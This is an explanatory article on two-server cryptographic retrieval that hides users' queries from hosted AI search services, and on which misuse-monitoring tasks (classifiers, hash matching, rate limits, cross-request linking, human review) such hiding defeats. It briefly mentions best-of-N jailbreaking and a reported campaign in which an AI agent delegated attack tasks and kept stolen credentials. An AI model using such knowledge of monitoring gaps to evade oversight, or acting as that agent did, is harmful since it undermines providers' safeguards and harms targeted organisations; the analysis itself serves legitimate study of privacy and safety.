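# Hiding Prompts from Hosted AI Retrieval with Two Non-Colluding Servers, and What Becomes of Misuse Monitoring

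## What a hosted retrieval service sees and what misuse monitoring needs

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, material that it did not learn in training. A search program finds documents relevant to the user's question, and the model receives them together with the question. Many organisations pay an outside company to run the search for them. The company providing this hosted service normally receives every query in readable form.

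Secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography, can avoid that. The user's software splits each query into two pieces that are meaningless alone and sends them to two servers under separate control. The servers use the pieces to find the right documents, but neither operator can read the query. This protects medical questions, legal strategy and trade secrets. It also hides the text that a company would ordinarily check for signs of misuse, such as someone gathering material for a cyberattack.

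### One query through an ordinary service

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a supplier can cancel a contract because of a new tariff. Her firm subscribes to a hosted service that searches a legal publisher's cases and commentary.

The search works on meaning more than on matching words. A program called an embedding model has already turned every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about, so that similar texts get similar lists. When the lawyer types her question, the same program turns it into a list of the same length. These lists are long. One calculation in *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-server retrieval system, uses 1,024 numbers per text.

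The service then scores each document by how closely its list points in the same direction as the question's. If every list has a geometric length of one, the service can compute the score by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. For example, with three numbers instead of a thousand, if the question is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a document at (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a document at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores only 0.48. The service returns the *k* documents with the highest scores, and *k* can be large. For finance, law and healthcare, Ming and colleagues cite engineering advice to fetch 100 to 150 documents per question. Finally, the language model receives the question and the documents and writes the answer.

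The lawyer is the *user*. The publisher is the *data owner*, which gives its collection to the service and sees individual questions only if the service passes them on. The *provider* is the company that runs the search and enforces its usage rules. It sees the query, the score of every document, the documents it sent back, the account and the time. The *model's host* is the company that runs the language model on its machines. It sees the question in plain text, the retrieved documents and the answer. One company may fill several of these roles.

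Sending the provider an embedding instead of the question does not keep the question private. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *PIR-RAG*, another design for private retrieval, describe embeddings as high-fidelity versions of the query and count sending either one as exposure.

In the two-server design, two servers do the search instead of a single machine with access to everything. The provider runs at most one of them, and a different organisation runs the other. The lawyer's computer makes the embedding itself, using a public embedding model, and splits it into two random-looking shares, one for each server. In Ming and colleagues' system, the publisher splits its documents in the same way, so neither server's operator can read the collection either. The servers and the lawyer's computer then exchange messages until her computer has identified and fetched the matching documents.

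After that, she sends the question and the documents to a language model, a step the two servers don't protect. If the model runs on another company's machines, that company reads the question and can monitor it as before. If she runs a downloadable model on her own computer, no outsider reads the question, and the retrieval service is the only outside party that could check for misuse.

### How each party may misbehave

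Cryptographers state what a system protects against by specifying how far each party may stray from the rules. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles, like a postal worker who delivers every postcard on time but reads them all. Wang and colleagues use the other common name, honest-but-curious.

A *malicious* party may do anything, including replacing messages with forgeries or discarding them.

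*Collusion* means that parties pass each other information that the protocol does not allow them to share. For example, two bank employees who each know half of a vault code collude if they tell each other their halves. Collusion is hard to notice because two servers that pool their shares may still do their normal work correctly, so they can look exactly the same from outside as two that do not.

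Ming and colleagues assume that both servers are semi-honest and do not collude, that data owners are honest, and that users may be malicious. The malicious user they have in mind wants to copy the publisher's database, and could, for example, set the match threshold so low that every document counts as a match. The servers guard against this by capping the number of results. Someone who follows the protocol while looking for ways into a power station's control system counts here as an honest user. A proof of security against malicious users therefore does not show whether the service helps people do harm, and the provider has to deal with that separately.

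### Six monitoring tasks

AI companies group at least six activities under "monitoring" or "safeguards" and speak of them as one, but these activities have very different data requirements.

| Task | Data it needs | For how long | Who must learn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a single request | The content of that request, often the answer too | Seconds | The software that serves or refuses the request |
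| Matching against known harmful items | One item and a list of known ones | Seconds, or longer after a match that the provider must report | The provider |
| Limiting rates | An account and a count of its requests | The period of the limit, such as an hour or a day | The software that admits requests |
| Linking related requests | Content or summaries from many requests, with a way to tell whose they are | Days or weeks | A security team, at the provider or at the customer |
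| Human investigation, appeals and legal reports | Readable text, its context and an identity | Until the case closes | Reviewers, the user, sometimes the police |
| Discovering new kinds of abuse | A broad view of traffic, including requests that no test flagged | Open-ended | The people who write the rules and build the tests |

For the first task, the main tool is the classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run alongside a conversation, each checking for one type of violation. When a classifier flags one, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A check like this can discard the text as soon as it finishes, so it is compatible with *zero data retention*, under which a provider keeps no prompts or answers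 after processing a request. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its rules.

Hash matching needs less judgment. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which a provider can compare with the fingerprints of files already identified as illegal. Anthropic does this for uploaded images, using databases of known child sexual abuse material. The method finds only what is on the list. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains in a footnote that American law requires the company to report apparent abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when the customer has zero retention. If a hidden query contained a matching image, the provider would have a flag but no image to review.

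Rate limits look like the easiest task to keep, because a provider can count requests without reading them. They matter against attacks that rely on repetition, such as "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. A simple count would catch the crudest version, but it would also flag legitimate heavy users such as a busy law firm, and an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts. A count is therefore only as effective as the provider's control over who may open an account. The servers of Ming and colleagues already enforce limits of this sort without reading any content, by capping the rounds of searching in each query and the number of documents it returns.

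Monitoring needs much more when it has to link requests across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access, or about which security tools can detect it. A system administrator might ask either question in ordinary work, so only the sequence is suspicious. To detect it, a monitor must still have the first question, or a summary of it, when the second arrives. Anthropic uses summaries for some purposes, though its software needs the readable text of each interaction to produce them. The software then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose behaviour looks harmful only in aggregate.

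According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools, including classifiers, hash-matching and blocklists, first flag accounts and conversations in ChatGPT. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated signal may miss intent or nuance. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, and a ban may extend to the same person's other accounts. Users can appeal. The company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Almost every step depends on a person reading text. A reviewer who has only a yes-or-no flag cannot tell whether someone asking about poison is researching a novel or planning to poison someone, and has little basis for judging an appeal unless the user discloses the query.

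The sixth task is to find forms of abuse that nobody has thought of yet, whereas the other automated checks look for something a person has already defined. To do this, Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics, compares unusual spikes in activity with an account's normal pattern, and checks its own records against outside reports. Its staff also watch social media and hacker forums, which requires no customer data. The rest of the work depends on searching old traffic for things nobody was looking for when it arrived, and a provider cannot do that if it never had the traffic in readable form.

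### The dispute over keeping business data

Privacy and monitoring came into open conflict over linking in 2026. On June 9, Anthropic stopped honouring the zero-retention agreements it had with some business customers for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It would now keep all prompts to these models, and their answers, for 30 days. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while Mythos is limited to approved partners. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

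The rule is still in force and now also covers the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both models. Under the current terms, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags something, and every instance is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. The original version, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, was somewhat stricter about access. It listed two cases in which an employee could read a conversation, a flag for potential *serious* harm or a written request from the customer. The current version refers to potential harm and gives the flag only as an example.

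Anthropic justifies the rule by the need to link requests. Espionage and extortion campaigns unfold over many requests, and a system that examines each request and then discards it will miss them. The company evidently believed this strongly enough to accept a commercial risk. In a risk report that Axios quoted, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. Both companies thought that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough, but they disagreed about whether the provider had to hold the text.

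Within two weeks that disagreement had narrowed. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative to the 30-day rule, developed with more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. A company can choose customer storage, customer keys or fully automated review without taking the others. Until the system reaches them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes that as a temporary concession which the company may withdraw, and real-time classifiers still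 check all of the traffic.

The new system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations. She also described an example of what Anthropic wants to catch, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This one documented campaign shows that such attacks happen, but not how often linking catches what single checks miss.

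The new arrangement moves the storage to the customer and takes Anthropic's staff out of the review, but the automated monitor still works on readable text. It can run any classifier Anthropic builds, compare new requests with earlier ones, and apply later tests to whatever is still in the window. With two-server retrieval, no machine outside the user's control ever holds the readable query, so there is nothing for such a monitor to read. Both servers have to carry out any check together as a computation on shares, and somebody has to decide beforehand what it tests and who learns the outcome. This leaves open which of the six tasks a provider can still carry out.

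## How a query is split into two shares and computed on

To hide the lawyer's question, her computer has to hide the thousand or so numbers in the question's embedding while still letting the two servers calculate with them. The computer hides every number the same way, so small examples are enough to explain the method.

### Splitting a number in two

The servers calculate with whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. *Modulo 97*, the numbers go from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. So 61 + 59 counts as 23, because 120 − 97 = 23. Negative numbers wrap around too, so −7 counts as 90.

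Suppose the secret is 23. The lawyer's computer picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 61, and sends it to server A. It then subtracts 61 from 23, which gives −38, or 59 modulo 97, and sends 59 to server B. 61 and 59 are *additive shares* of 23, and anyone who has both can add them modulo 97 to recover the secret. That includes an eavesdropper who captures both messages, so the computer sends them over encrypted connections.

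Server A's operator has only the 61. If the secret is 23, server B must have received 59. If it is 24, server B received 60, and if it is 0, 36. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one value of the missing share, and the 61 doesn't make any of them more likely, because the computer picked it without regard to the secret. Server B's operator also learns nothing from its share, since subtracting a random number from 23 gives a random number, and a faster computer would not help either operator.

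Real systems use a much larger modulus. Ming and colleagues use 2⁶⁴ − 59, the largest prime that fits into 64 bits. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-server system that predicts how strongly a confidential drug candidate binds to a protein. The system uses 2⁶⁴ itself, because a 64-bit processor already drops anything beyond 64 bits.

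### Adding and multiplying

The servers can add two shared numbers without communicating. Suppose they also hold 90 and 47, which are shares of 40. Server A adds 61 and 90 and gets 54, while server B adds 59 and 47 and gets 9. These are shares of 63, which is 23 + 40. Multiplying by a known number is just as easy. To triple 23, each server triples its own share, which gives 86 and 80, shares of 69. To add a known number, only one server adds it, because otherwise it would count twice.

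If the documents were public, the servers could compute every similarity score this way, because they would only be multiplying hidden query numbers by known document numbers. Ming and colleagues hide the publisher's documents too, so their servers have to multiply two hidden numbers.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each secret is the sum of two shares, the product expands into four smaller products. Each server can compute the product of its own two shares, but each of the other two products combines a share from server A with a share from server B.

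Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, solved this by preparing random multiplications in advance. In the two-server version, a *trusted dealer*, a party that takes no part in answering queries, picks two random numbers and multiplies them. It then splits all three numbers between the servers. Cryptographers call these three numbers a *Beaver triple*. Say the dealer picks 12 and 30. Their product is 360, or 69 modulo 97. The servers want to multiply the secrets 5 and 7, and hold these shares:

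| Number | Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret, *x* | 5 | 45 | 57 |
| Second secret, *y* | 7 | 88 | 16 |
| Random helper, *a* | 12 | 70 | 39 |
| Random helper, *b* | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Product of the helpers, *c* | 69 | 93 | 73 |

Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. Server A gets 72 and 77, and server B gets 18 and 94. They send each other these results and nothing else. Both servers can now compute *d* = 72 + 18 = 90, which is 5 − 12, and *e* = 77 + 94 = 74, which is 7 − 30. Combining shares to reveal a value is called *opening* it.

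Since *x* is *a* + *d* and *y* is *b* + *e*, the product of the secrets is

*xy* = *c* + *d·b* + *e·a* + *d·e*.

Both servers know *d* and *e*, so they only have to multiply their shares by known numbers:

- Server A computes 93 + 90 × 11 + 74 × 70 + 90 × 74, which is 22 modulo 97.
- Server B computes 73 + 90 × 19 + 74 × 39, which is 13.

Only server A adds *d·e*, for the same reason that only one server adds a known number. The two results are shares of 35, the correct product, and neither operator has learned 5, 7 or 35.

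The operators learn nothing from the opened numbers because the dealer chose the helpers at random. The operators see that *x* − *a* is 90. If *x* were 6 instead of 5, *a* would have to be 13 instead of 12, and the dealer was equally likely to pick either.

A multiplication takes one *round*, in which each server sends a message and waits for the other's. A server can send the numbers for many multiplications in one round.

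### From products to a similarity score

In the earlier example, the question (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the document (0.8, 0.6, 0) had a score of 0.96. Shares must be whole numbers, so the user and the publisher multiply every fraction by an agreed scale and round the result, which is called *fixed-point encoding*. With a scale of 10, the lists become (6, 8, 0) and (8, 6, 0).

The servers hold shares of all six numbers. They use one Beaver triple for each of the three positions and exchange all the opened numbers in a single round. Each server then adds its three product shares. The two totals are shares of 48 + 48 + 0 = 96. Both lists were scaled up by 10, so the user divides by 100 to get 0.96.

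This relies on both lists having length one before anyone splits them. An earlier design for private search, *Don't forget private retrieval* (Zyskind, South and Pentland, 2023), adjusts the lengths beforehand for the same reason, which spares the servers a computationally intensive calculation on shares.

The example only just fits within the modulus of 97. Embeddings also contain negative numbers, which systems represent using the upper half of the circle. The number 96 would then mean −1, so an excellent match would look like a score of −0.01. The same thing can happen with large numbers. Ming and colleagues use a scale of 2³², so an untrimmed score would carry a factor of 2⁶⁴, which is too big for their modulus. They therefore divide every product by 2³² and drop the remainder, a step called *truncation*. Pentyala and colleagues use a scale of 2¹⁶, which leaves enough room to add up all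 the products and truncate once.

Truncating shares takes some care, because the truncated shares may not add up to the truncated secret. Suppose the servers hold 23 as the shares 61 and 59, modulo 97, and want to drop its last digit. Dropping the last digit of each share would give 6 and 5, which add up to 11 instead of 2. In the method Pentyala and colleagues use, one server negates its share, truncates the result and negates it again. Here the negative of 59 is 38, which becomes 3 and then −3. The sum is 6 − 3 = 3, only one away from the correct answer. The result is badly wrong if server A's random share is smaller than the secret. That would happen about a quarter of the time with 23 modulo 97, but hardly ever with a small secret and a modulus of 2⁶⁴.

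The rounding seems to do little harm to search results. Ming and colleagues compared whole-number scores with ordinary ones on a collection of 171,332 documents and got the same documents with both, whether they fetched 16 or 1,024.

### Comparing a hidden score with a hidden threshold

The servers now have to find out which scores are high enough without seeing any of them. Server A cannot tell from its own share. If its share is 61, the score could be 23 or 90, depending on whether server B's share is 59 or 29. Older methods convert the shares into binary digits and work out what carries over from one digit to the next, which can take many rounds of communication.

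*Function Secret Sharing* (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2015) introduced a technique that hides the test instead of the number. Someone who knows the test splits it into two keys, one for each server. Each server applies its key to the same input, which both servers know, and the two outputs are shares of the answer.

The simplest such key is a table. Suppose the hidden test is "is the input below 3?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the input can be anything from 0 to 4. Whoever makes the keys fills server A's table with random numbers and chooses server B's so that each column adds up to the right answer modulo 97:

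| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Server A's key | 14 | 80 | 55 | 9 | 71 |
| Server B's key | 84 | 18 | 43 | 88 | 26 |

For the input 1, server A looks up 80 and server B looks up 18, which add up to 98, or 1 modulo 97. Each table alone is a row of random numbers, so neither operator can tell where the answers change from 1 to 0.

A table for 64-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries. A *distributed comparison function* (DCF) replaces it with a short key. The program that makes the keys takes the threshold and the value to output for inputs below it. The keys depend on a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. The same seed always gives the same string.

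The possible inputs form a tree that branches at each binary digit, left for 0 and right for 1. Each server's key contains its own random seed for the root and a list of corrections, one per level, that is the same in both keys. To evaluate an input, a server starts at the root and follows the input's digits. At each level, it expands its current seed into two, one for each branch, keeps the seed for the branch it is following, and applies that level's correction. It also collects a small number at each step, and the total is its share of the answer.

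Suppose the threshold is 6 (110 in binary) and the input is 5 (101). Both begin with 1, so after one step the servers still have different seeds and the comparison is undecided. At the second digit the input goes left (0) and the threshold goes right (1), so the input is smaller, and the corrections make the two numbers collected at this step add up to 1. From then on the servers have identical seeds, so whatever else they collect cancels out. Neither operator can see at which digit the paths split, because finding it would require the other server's seed.

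*Secure Computation with Preprocessing via Function Secret Sharing* (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2019) presents a protocol that compares 64-bit numbers in one round, in which each server sends 64 bits. The earlier protocol used as a comparison in the paper needed 12 rounds and 1,120 bits. However, the new protocol needs more material prepared in advance, 33,000 bits instead of about 300. *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* (Boyle, Chandran and colleagues, 2020) later made distributed comparison function (DCF) keys about four times shorter.

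Both servers have to apply their keys to the same known input, but the score is secret. So they first add a random number to it, called a *mask*, which neither of them knows. Suppose the score is 23, held as the shares 61 and 59 modulo 97, and the servers need to test whether it is below 40. Whoever makes the keys picks a random mask, say 70, and gives the servers shares of it, 20 and 50. Server A sends 61 + 20 = 81, and server B sends 59 + 50 = 109, which reduces to 12. Both can now compute 81 + 12 = 93, which is 23 + 70. Every score is equally compatible with 93, because every mask was equally likely.

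The test has to move by the same amount. Adding 70 turns the scores from 0 to 39 into the numbers from 70 to 96 and from 0 to 12, because the range runs past the end of the circle. Ming and colleagues handle this with two comparisons and a correction, which the servers add up as shares:

- The comparison "below 70?" contributes −1 for yes. The answer for 93 is no, so it contributes 0.
- The comparison "below 13?" contributes 1 for yes. The answer is again no, so it contributes 0.
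- The correction is 1 if the range runs past the end, as it does here.

The total is 1, so the score is below 40. A score of 60 would have become 33, and the total would have been −1 + 0 + 1 = 0.

The servers must hold the correction as shares too. If the operators knew that it was 1, they would know that the mask was at least 57, and the opened 93 would then rule out 57 of the 97 possible scores. *ARIANN* (2020), a system for private machine learning, leaves out the correction and accepts the resulting errors. These affect less than one comparison in a million because its numbers are usually far from the end of the circle.

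### Why each mask works only once

A mask hides a number perfectly only if the servers don't reuse it for another number. Suppose they also add 70 to a score of 30 and open the result, 100, which is 3 modulo 97. Anyone can then subtract the opened 93 from 3, modulo 97, and get 7, the exact difference between the two scores. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a two-server system for running language models on hidden prompts, therefore uses a new mask for every number and new prepared material for every run.

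The same is true of the helpers in a Beaver triple. If the servers used the same triples for two queries, either operator could subtract the opened numbers and find the difference between the two embeddings at every position. An operator that already knew one of the queries, perhaps because an employee had sent it as a test, could then work out the other query's complete embedding. Each document needs its own masks for the same reason. Opening the *same* number twice with the same mask is harmless, because the operators see nothing new.

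Beaver compared his prepared products to a one-time pad, a list of random digits that two people use to encrypt messages and cross off as they go. Like the digits, the products run out and have to be replaced. Ma and colleagues needed about 13.7 gigabytes of keys to process one text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with the small language model BERT-base.

### What a security proof promises

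During a search, each server receives many numbers. To prove that these numbers reveal nothing, cryptographers show that someone who didn't know the secret could have made them up. In the textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek define a party's *view* as its own input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. They then imagine an ideal arrangement in which a trustworthy person collects the inputs, does the calculation and hands out only the agreed results.

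A protocol is secure if a program called a *simulator* can use only what the party would have in that ideal arrangement to produce a fake view that no practical test can tell from a real one. The simulator never receives the secret, so a real view cannot help anyone find the secret.

For the multiplication of 5 and 7, the simulator can draw random numbers for server A's shares and for the opened values *d* and *e*, since they are random in the real protocol too. Ming and colleagues prove that their search is private in this way. Their simulator draws random numbers for the shares and the masked values, and uses a separate simulator for the DCF keys.

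The simulator does receive the agreed results, so if the servers ran a test for harmful content and opened the answer, the definition would allow an operator to learn whatever can be worked out from that answer. This version of the definition also covers only semi-honest servers. A server that changes its share changes the result, and the other server can detect this only if the protocol adds protection such as authentication codes on the shares.

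Four parts of the protocol are secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, if the random numbers are truly random: the splitting, the additions, the multiplications with Beaver triples and the opening of masked numbers. In practice, computers often produce the random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, and the guarantee is then only as strong as the generator.

DCF keys always depend on a pseudorandom generator. Given unlimited time, server A's operator could try every possible seed for server B with every threshold until one combination reproduced the corrections in server A's key. In the example above, one of the hidden thresholds, 70, was the mask, so the operator could subtract it from the opened 93 to get the score. Ming and colleagues and Pentyala and colleagues both use 128-bit seeds, so there are 2¹²⁸ seeds to try. That is too many for any computer unless somebody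 finds a weakness in the generator.

Keeping the speed may require an assumption of this kind. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai studied the related problem of testing whether two hidden strings are equal. They proved that a protocol with the smallest possible exchange, one message each way no longer than the strings, can exist only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

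### The trusted dealer

The dealer never sees a query, but it knows every mask it hands out. If it gave the masks to either server, that server's operator could subtract them from the opened numbers and read the query. A dishonest dealer could also hand out triples that do not multiply correctly, which would make the results wrong. Pentyala and colleagues therefore assume that the dealer produces correct values and does not collude with either server.

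If the provider runs one of the servers, it must not also be the dealer, because it could then read everything by itself. Ming and colleagues suggest giving the role to the data owner, which is the legal publisher in the earlier example. The lawyer would then have to trust the publisher not to work with either server, and the servers not to work with each other. She relies less on a dealer for the search itself, because her own computer makes the keys for the thresholds it wants to test. The dealer supplies the Beaver triples and the keys that enforce the service's limits.

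The servers can also do without a dealer by using another secure protocol to produce the random values together in advance. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai point to efficient ways of making the keys when the numbers are not too large, and to slower general methods otherwise. Removing the dealer leaves one less party to trust but adds computation and communication.

Published speeds generally leave out the dealer's work, which could be considerable. Ming and colleagues did not measure it because the dealer finishes before any query arrives. Zyskind and colleagues did not measure it either. If every multiplication uses its own triple, as in Ming and colleagues' algorithm, one query against 131,072 documents with 1,024 numbers each uses about 134 million triples. At 64 bits per number, that is roughly three gigabytes for each server, although sharing the query's masks across documents would reduce it.

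## How two servers find and fetch documents for a hidden query

The servers can now score hidden embeddings and compare the scores with hidden thresholds. A retrieval service also has to deliver the text of the matching documents without revealing to either operator which ones they are. Cryptographers solved this delivery problem first, for users who already know which record they want.

### Fetching a known record

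Suppose both servers hold the same four records, each four bits long, and the lawyer wants record 3. *Private information retrieval* (PIR) lets her fetch it without either operator learning her choice. *Private Information Retrieval*, by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, describes a simple two-server method from 1995.

The lawyer's computer flips a coin for each record to decide whether to put it on a list. Say the coins select records 1 and 4. Her computer sends this list to server A. It sends server B the same list, except that it adds record 3 if it was missing or removes it if it was there. Server B's list is therefore 1, 3 and 4.

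Each server combines the records on its list using *exclusive or* (XOR), which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree.

| Record | Content | On server A's list | On server B's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1010 | no | no |
| 3 | 1101 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0011 | yes | yes |
| XOR of the listed records | | 0101 | 1000 |

Her computer takes the XOR of the two answers and gets 1101, which is record 3. Records 1 and 4 went into both answers, and the XOR of any string with itself is all zeros, so they cancel out.

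Server A's operator sees a list chosen entirely by coin flips. Server B's list is just as random, because reversing the result of one fair coin still gives a fair coin. Each of the 16 possible lists is equally likely whichever record she wants, so neither operator could work out her choice alone, even with unlimited computing power. But if the operators compared their lists, they would see her choice immediately. Chor and colleagues show that secrecy this strong with a single server essentially forces the user to download the whole database.

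The method needs one bit per record in each request, or about four megabytes per server for 33.5 million records. A *distributed point function*, which Gilboa and Ishai introduced, makes the request much smaller. It is function secret sharing for the test "is this the wanted record?" The lawyer's computer splits the test into two short keys, one for each server. Each server applies its key to every record number and gets one bit for each. The two servers' bits differ only at record 3, so they serve as the two lists in the table.

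The keys work much like those of the distributed comparison function, so the privacy of the request now depends on a pseudorandom generator. Boyle and colleagues made the keys about four times shorter than in their earlier design, which reduced a request for one of 33.5 million records to about 2,500 bits per server.

The servers' work does not shrink in the same way. Each must still read and combine every record on its random list, which contains about half of the records. A list with only a few entries would reveal which records the user might want.

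### Searching without a record number

Standard PIR requires a record number, but the lawyer has only a question and does not know that the case she needs is record 3. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a private retrieval system that starts from keywords, gives this as the reason standard PIR does not fit RAG. The servers have to compare the lawyer's question with the collection before she can fetch anything.

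Ordinary search engines rarely compare a question with every document. Some sort similar documents into clusters and look only in the nearest ones. Others link each document to its closest neighbours and follow the links towards better matches. In both cases, the question determines which documents the search examines, so an operator who can watch the search learns roughly what the question is about. A private search must therefore either score every document, as Ming and colleagues do, or hide which parts of the index it uses.

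### Finding the best matches by bisection

Before any query arrives, the publisher pads all the texts to the same length and splits them between the servers along with their embeddings. Suppose there are 131,072 documents and the lawyer will accept 12 to 16 of them.

Using Beaver triples, the servers first score every document against her hidden question, which leaves them with shares of 131,072 similarity scores.

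Sorting these scores would take a great many hidden comparisons. Ming and colleagues avoid sorting because the language model needs the best documents but not their exact order. Instead, the lawyer's computer only has to find a threshold that 12 to 16 documents reach. It does this by *bisection*, the way someone guesses a number after hearing "higher" or "lower".

The scores lie between −1 and 1, so her computer starts with a threshold of 0. It makes comparison keys for this threshold and sends them to the servers, which apply them to every score. For each document, the servers obtain shares of 1 if the score reaches the threshold and shares of 0 if it does not. Each server adds up its own shares and returns the total. Her computer combines the two totals and learns how many documents reached the threshold, while the operators learn neither the threshold nor the count. With invented counts,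 the search could go like this:

| Round | Threshold | Documents that reach it | What her computer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 118,402 | Raises the threshold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2,310 | Raises it |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | Lowers it |
| 4 | 0.625 | 71 | Raises it |
| 5 | 0.6875 | 14 | Saves this threshold |

Her computer still continues to round 13, because stopping early would give the operators a hint about the question. The number of rounds depends only on *N*, the size of the collection, and *k′*, the largest number of documents the user will accept:

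rounds = log₂(*N* / *k′*) = log₂(131,072 / 16) = 13, rounded up where necessary.

Each round of bisection halves the range of scores rather than the number of remaining documents, so thirteen rounds may not be enough when many documents have very close scores. Ming and colleagues therefore tested the formula on five collections of between 3,633 and 594,977 documents. The searches needed six or seven rounds on average. None needed more than the formula allowed, but the slowest search in every collection used all the allowed rounds. If a search runs out of rounds, the user can continue it in another query.

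After the last round, the lawyer's computer returns to the saved threshold and the servers apply it once more. This time they keep the individual results, a list of 131,072 zeros and ones that they hold as shares. They check that the list is valid and does not select more documents than the service allows. Each server then sends its share to her computer, which adds the shares and finds the positions of the ones.

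Now that she has the record numbers, she can use PIR to fetch the texts. The XOR method requires identical records on both servers, but here each server holds a different random-looking share of every text. Ming and colleagues therefore use one-server PIR, in which she encrypts the record number so that a server can calculate with it but not read it. Her computer fetches one share of each text from each server and adds the two shares together. The servers also multiply their answers by the hidden list, so she can obtain only the documents her search selected.

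### What one query costs

In this example, each server makes 1,703,936 comparisons over 13 rounds with 131,072 documents. Checking every entry of the final list adds another 131,072, and checking the total adds one, for a total of 1,835,009. Ming and colleagues' formula gives this number, but it seems to leave out the final pass with the saved threshold. Including that pass brings the number to nearly two million.

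They timed the search on a machine with 48 processor cores:

| Documents in the collection | Documents found | Rounds | Server time | Data between the servers | Data between user and servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 16 | 13 | 0.751 s | 35.7 MB | 2.2 MB |
| 131,072 | 128 | 10 | 0.594 s | 29.4 MB | 2.2 MB |
| 1,048,576 | 16 | 16 | 6.89 s | 335.5 MB | 16.9 MB |

Asking for more documents makes the search faster, because a less selective threshold takes fewer rounds to find. Finding 1,024 documents among 131,072 took 0.448 seconds. The method suits services that fetch many documents per question.

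An unprotected search took 0.076 seconds for the smaller collection and 0.638 seconds for the larger one, so the private search took about ten times as long. The unprotected program also scored every document and then sorted all the scores. A commercial service whose index skips most documents would be faster, so a customer switching from one would probably notice a bigger slowdown.

The server times do not include network delays. To estimate these, Ming and colleagues placed one server in Singapore and the other in Hong Kong with the user, and measured the connections. A round trip between the servers took 33 milliseconds. At that speed, communication would add 7.17 seconds to the search of a million documents, for a total of about 14 seconds. For 128 documents out of 131,072, it would add 1.45 seconds.

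Fetching 16 texts took another 0.058 seconds of server time with the smaller collection and 0.166 seconds with the larger one. Fetching 128 texts from the smaller collection took 0.461 seconds, nearly as long as finding them.

The traffic figures may be too low because the formula behind them omits the length of the embeddings. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, traffic between the servers grows with that length. If the servers opened two numbers for every multiplication, as in the basic Beaver method, they would exchange more than four gigabytes per query with the smaller collection. They could avoid most of this traffic by opening the masked documents once, before the first query, and reusing the result.

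A second problem is that the published algorithm uses one mask for all the scores in a round, which reveals the differences between them. The security proof assumes a separate mask for each score. The algorithm uses a single mask because the lawyer's computer sends one set of keys per round, about four kilobytes, and the servers apply it to every document. Separate masks need separate keys, so the computer would have to send about 550 megabytes per round unless the dealer supplied the keys in advance.

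Hua and Xiao (2026) found similar speeds when they independently tested the protocol as published, for their paper on *Spruce*, a newer two-server system. They ran Ming and colleagues' program on four collections with embeddings of 768 numbers, and calculated the network time for a fast connection between nearby servers. A query took 1.4 seconds with about 383,000 documents and 21.7 seconds with 5.4 million.

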